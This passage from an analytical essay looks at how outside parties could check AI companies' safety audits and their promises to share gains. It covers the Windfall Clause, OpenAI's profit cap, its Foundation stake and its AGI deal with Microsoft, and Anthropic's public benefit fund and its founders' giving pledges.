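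- At level 2, it looks more deeply and more widely at how the company works, and relies less on the company's own account.
- Level 3 moves towards continuous checking.
- Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

They recommend the first level as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading few. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed a report that Anthropic had written, and that kind of review ranks near the bottom of any such scale. A team with employee-level access could do much more. For instance, it might have noticed that a filter wasn't running, if it had thought to check the contractors' platforms.

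An appendix to the proposal discusses alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, the arrangement under which Gujarat's factories bought false readings. The obvious alternative is a common fund, from which an independent body could assign the auditors. If five developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1% of it, the fund would have $100 million a year, or $20 million for each company's audit. The fund's managers would need to have no stake in the audit results, unlike the carbon registries that earn more when they issue more credits.

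Finding independent auditors may be harder than paying for them. Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and Anthropic's policy notes that there are no well-established organisations for this kind of review. The few people who can do it are also people AI companies want to hire. Someone who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move is improper, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company one day has a reason to be lenient with it, and a common fund would not remove that reason.

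## AI companies' promises to share their gains

Promises about money should be easier to check than promises about safety, because anyone can read a publicly traded company's revenue, while outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI model is dangerous. AI companies and their founders have made several financial promises, worth hundreds of billions of dollars on paper. They have tied these promises to profits, revenue, shares and, in one contract, the arrival of human-level AI.

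### A share of a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the most detailed proposal, was written before there was any windfall to share. It suggested that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of any future profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rate depends on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

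| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | The bracket if world output is $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

A company that earned $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion, and one that earned $5 trillion would owe $771 billion, or 15% of its profit. In O'Keefe's example, set in 2060, a company with a $5 trillion profit would owe only $488 billion, because the world economy has grown to $268 trillion and more of the profit falls into the lower brackets.

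Alphabet, Google's parent company, already earns enough to pass the bottom threshold. It earned about $132 billion in 2025, slightly more than 0.1% of world output, so it would have owed something like $150 million. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small early payments like this to show that signatories were serious and to test the system.

Signing a windfall clause has a low expected cost as long as the windfall is unlikely. "The Windfall Clause" puts that cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars for a hypothetical company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in 2010 dollars in that year alone, while the $649 million covers all the years to come. The low expected cost also helps legally, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what managers could expect when they agreed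 to it. Directors could therefore probably sign even though the eventual bill might be enormous.

### Getting out of the clause

A company will want to escape a promise that costs almost nothing to make and hundreds of billions of dollars to keep. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who has since worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, raised this problem in 2020. *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* quotes his example of a company with $11 trillion in yearly profits, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid the clause for that year alone. His figure assumes a clause that takes nearly everything. At O'Keefe's rates and today's world output, the company would owe about $2 trillion, which would still justify spending heavily on lawyers.

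A company could reduce what it owes by splitting up. One firm that earns $2.4 trillion would owe $251 billion, but two firms that earn $1.2 trillion each would owe about $22 billion between them. A careful contract could count related firms together. Contracts would be harder to write for a company that spends its earnings on new data centres before they count as profit, or one that defines profit so narrowly that it reports little, as some film studios do. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies might exploit loopholes or accounting tricks. They think good drafting would prevent some of this, but not a deliberate breach.

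It isn't clear what a court would do if a company refused to pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, and *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a companion post on English law, warn that ordinary contract damages may not properly compensate the other party and that courts often wouldn't order the company to do what it promised. Drafters could write the sum owed into the contract, but a judge might strike that out as a disguised penalty. The student recommends asking an experienced barrister for an opinion, which seems sensible for a contract worth trillions. The clause also needs a named recipient, because nobody in particular could sue over a debt owed to humanity in general.

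The recipient also matters because, as *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* suggests, the clause might make competition between AI companies more dangerous. A chief executive normally keeps only a small part of the company's profits, but one who could direct hundreds of billions in donations would have more to gain from winning the race. This worry mostly disappears if somebody else chooses where the money goes. O'Keefe and colleagues left the choice of distributor to later work.

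The most obvious objection to a windfall clause is that governments should just tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, but answer that a clause needs only the agreement of individual firms and that the money could be spent in countries where the company pays no tax. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle-ground approach for cases where taxes can't cope with a near-monopoly's profits. No leading AI company seems to have signed such a clause.

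### What counts as profit

Anthropic had to publish its results before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so we can now see what a promise based on profit would have paid. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The net result also includes items such as interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owes.

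The table below shows what Anthropic would have owed for the quarter at the two rates the Cali Fund suggests. The last two rows use the company's own "adjusted" profits, from Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026).

| Base | Amount | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | 0.1% | $17 million |
| Operating profit | −$0.567 billion | 1% | Nothing |
| Net profit | −$23.3 billion | 1% | Nothing |
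| Adjusted operating profit | $2.46 billion | 1% | $25 million |
| Adjusted net profit | $3.17 billion | 1% | $32 million |

A company that could choose the base for its payment would pay nothing. One quarter earlier, revenue was a third lower but operating profit was $974 million, so the same 1% would have come to almost $10 million.

Neither loss means that the business was failing. The operating loss came mainly from about $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $1.96 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Keeping its promise to match gifts therefore eliminated a profit on which another promise to give money away might have depended.

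Anthropic's net loss includes about $21.9 billion of charges, mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors valued the company more highly, the shares it might have to hand over became worth more, and its accounts recorded the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the same explanation for a roughly $80 billion loss in the first half of the year, and points out that cash flow over those six months was positive by $3.9 billion.

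The adjusted figures leave out the gift-matching and employees' pay in shares. This is a reasonable way to judge the underlying business, but the company decides what to leave out. A company seeking investors removes costs to make its profit look larger, unlike a film studio, which adds costs to shrink a profit it has to share. A contract that said only "1% of profit" would leave room for dispute over which of these figures it meant.

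Someone who owns 5% of the shares avoids that argument. The share price reflects what investors think the $17 billion and the $23.3 billion mean for future profits. At the offering, they valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, Anthropic would owe nothing, since even its adjusted operating profit is only about $10 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

Shares have weaknesses too. When a company creates new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. This does little harm if buyers pay a fair price, but a lot if the company gives shares away or sells them cheaply to friends. A holder can also lose out when the company moves valuable business into another firm, as television studios did by selling shows too cheaply to their own networks. In both cases other shareholders also lose, and they have lawyers who can challenge the company.

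### OpenAI's cap and its replacement

OpenAI has tried both methods. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for those in the first round. Anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. This was a kind of binding windfall clause, with a threshold based on how much investors had put in.

Suppose investors have put in $60 billion and their returns are capped at an average of 20 times their money. They can then take $1.2 trillion before the nonprofit receives anything. The table compares this with the nonprofit simply owning 26% of the shares. The figures for the cap are invented and leave out any smaller claims the nonprofit had.

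| What the company turns out to be worth | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.85 trillion | Nothing | $0.22 trillion |
| $1.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.39 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The cap gives the public almost everything if AI is as lucrative as its makers hope, but nothing if it is only a very good business. OpenAI could also renegotiate the cap with its investors. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. In the example, ten years at that rate would raise it from $1.2 trillion to $7.4 trillion. The nonprofit's part of a $10 trillion company would then fall to $2.6 trillion, no more than it gets from the shares.

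OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which restores some of the potential gains it gave up. AI Coachella Valley (2026) puts the stake at roughly $220 billion, which fits the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

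The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion, about 11% of the stake, initially on health and on protecting society against risks from AI. The announcement set no date. American private foundations generally have to pay out around 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, a $220 billion fund would spend $11 billion a year and meet the pledge in a little over two years.

Because a charity owned the original company, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the restructuring and attached conditions. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and Delaware's attorney general must get advance notice of major changes in governance. The conditions deal mostly with control and less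 with how fast the Foundation should spend. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

### Paying Microsoft until AGI

The only AI sharing arrangement that has involved large regular payments is between two companies, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 in return for rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. Quartz (2026), citing a source who spoke to CNBC, gives the share as 20%. Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Each company therefore counted some of the revenue on which it owed the other a share.

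OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft were to end when OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes the definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built such a system. Microsoft would then lose access to the new technology, and OpenAI could stop paying.

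OpenAI was left to decide whether its own debt to Microsoft had ended by judging whether it had built AGI, which nobody knows how to test for. It stood to gain from finding that its model had crossed this threshold, whereas an AI company gains from finding that its model hasn't crossed a safety threshold. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could assess whether a system met that definition, but the accountant would have been OpenAI's.

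In October 2025, alongside the restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The revenue share would continue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI still decided when to declare AGI, but it could no longer end the payments alone, which had been the risk for Microsoft. The announcement didn't name the experts or explain how they would test a system's performance across most of the world's paid work.

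Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the clause through its versions, quotes a joint statement of 27 February 2026 in which Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April they dropped both. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* give identical terms. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share. Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 but loses its exclusivity. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times.

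Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the cap on OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, but The Information reported that it is $38 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimated saving for OpenAI of $97 billion through 2030, so without the cap the payments would have come to about $135 billion. At a 20% share, that corresponds to revenue of $675 billion. OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue and owe nothing on the rest.

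The cap on OpenAI's total payments can weaken its incentive to understate revenue. Without the cap, OpenAI would permanently save $200 million for every $1 billion of sales it left out or assigned to another category. If OpenAI will reach the cap anyway, leaving out $1 billion only delays the payment. As with WHO's fixed yearly charge for flu vaccine makers, the beneficiary gives up further growth in payments but has less to check.

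Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's shares after the restructuring, and money that OpenAI keeps makes those shares more valuable, so in principle Microsoft gets back about $26 billion of the $97 billion. By the same arithmetic, the OpenAI Foundation gains about $25 billion, the same amount as its spending pledge.

Microsoft got a vague trigger removed because it had something to offer in return and could have caused OpenAI trouble in court. A charity or country relying on a promise tied to AGI would have neither advantage.

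### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic's promises are almost entirely in shares. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) sets up a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, counts 846.8 million shares in the fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimates that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and the matches would add about $53 billion. Other shareholders pay for this, since each donated share reduces their part of the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the large expense that the matching has already added to Anthropic's accounts.

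The fund's 5% holding has probably shrunk to about 4.7%. Anthropic calculated the 5% from all the shares that existed or could be issued as of 30 June, but a value of $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83 implies about 18 billion shares. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price, which would mean the board could next add shares at $124.50.

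How much the board can add after that depends on how one reads "every 50%". If each step is half of the original $83, the steps fall at $124.50, $166, $207.50 and so on, and a tenfold rise contains 18 of them, which would let the board add 36% of the company. If each step is 50% above the last one, they fall at $124.50, $186.75, $280 and so on, and a tenfold rise contains only five, which would let it add 10%. Before any dilution, the fund could end up with as much as 41% of Anthropic on the first reading and 15% on the second. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the milestones, but they matter less than they might because the board can decline to add anything at any step.

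Anthropic also owns the fund, which is a subsidiary rather than a charity. Anthropic says this lets it switch between different forms of giving. The money might go to nonprofits or straight to "specific populations", such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The only firm limit in the announcement is that the fund won't spend its Anthropic shares on lobbying or politics. Anthropic still owns the shares through the fund, and nobody outside the company has received anything yet.

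The founders' pledge is larger and less binding. The seven founders own about 1.69 billion shares and have each promised to give away 80% of their stake, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In the filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't fixed the recipients or the timing, and they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, traces the pledge to an essay in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". There is no reason to doubt that he means it, but any founder can drop the pledge without paying a fine or explaining why.

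The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Each could give away up to 98% of the shares he or she owned at the offering and still have a say in how to cast those votes.

Anthropic presents its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on its board. The company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation allows its directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. So it gave the trustees a class of shares with the power to elect directors. The number they could elect was to rise in stages from one of five to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They can now choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale.

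The trust affects the sharing of gains indirectly. Its shares don't entitle it to any money, and it has no duty to collect the founders' pledges. But it elects most of the board that decides whether the fund gets its extra 2%. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would mean it can act independently only as long as they allow it.

### A fund that the public owns

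A government could collect a share of the gains itself. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. Every citizen would have a stake, and the returns could go directly to them. OpenAI left open how to fill the fund, and therefore who would owe money to it.

If a government did get the shares, it would have no self-assessed bill to check. But if Anthropic's 5% belonged to the American public, it would come to only about $220 a person, once. To replace anyone's wages, a fund would need large stakes in many companies, or the companies would have to become much more valuable. A government that owned those stakes would also earn more if it regulated AI lightly. And a national fund would leave out most of the world, whereas the Windfall Clause could pay people anywhere.

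Public ownership doesn't make a promise to share gains permanent either. Alaska puts part of its oil royalties into a fund and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, so people received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because the formula in the law couldn't force the legislature to spend the money. Alaskans could at least vote the governor out, and in 2018 he dropped his re-election campaign when he was far behind.

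### What the accounts can prove

These promises differ a good deal in who could take a broken one to court.

| Promise | What the obligor shares | Who chooses the recipients | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Left open | The recipient named in the contract |
| OpenAI's 2019 cap | Returns above investors' ceiling | The nonprofit | State attorneys general |
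| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of the shares | The Foundation | State attorneys general |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, up to a cap | Microsoft keeps the money | Microsoft |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of the shares, more if the board agrees | Anthropic | Shareholders, in theory |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80% of their own shares | The founders | Nobody |

The relevant law for Anthropic's fund is Delaware's, which lets only shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders who sued for more generosity would therefore be paying for it through their own shares. A suit would also be hard to win, because the experts interviewed in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide leeway to decide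 how to measure public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the reporter that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

A listed company gives outsiders a lot to check. An auditor examines its yearly accounts, and although the company hires and pays that auditor, a public body oversees the profession. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over false statements in the prospectus. So somebody would be punished for inventing Anthropic's revenue, the number of shares in its fund or the cost of its gift-matching. But the third-quarter results were unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and the prospectus carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission hasn't judged its accuracy.

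Financial disclosure rules exist to tell investors what a company earned and owes, and they do much less for the people a gift is meant to help. American directors and senior executives must report gifts of their own company's shares within two business days, so the public will be able to see when Dario Amodei gives shares away. It may not see where they end up. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which they recommend grants whenever they like, and the law sets no deadline for paying the money out. A founder could fulfill his whole pledge by moving his shares into such an account, and a food bank could still be waiting for the money ten years later.

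As a US charity, the OpenAI Foundation has to file a public return each year that lists its larger grants, so anyone can see which organisations received them. Anthropic's fund is an ordinary company and doesn't have to file one. Even a public return doesn't show whether a grant to retrain workers retrained anyone. If the fund sends money directly to displaced workers, checking would mean asking a sample of them whether they received it, much as the Gujarat researchers sent people back to the chimneys to check the readings.

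ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that nonprofits are already preparing to grow because of these promises. Most of the shares can't move until spring 2027 at the earliest. In one of its smaller gifts, separate from the fund, Anthropic pledged $50 million, to last through 2027, to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco area. By late November, the first $500,000 had gone to a food bank, a winter shelter, a charity called GLIDE and the firefighters' toy programme.
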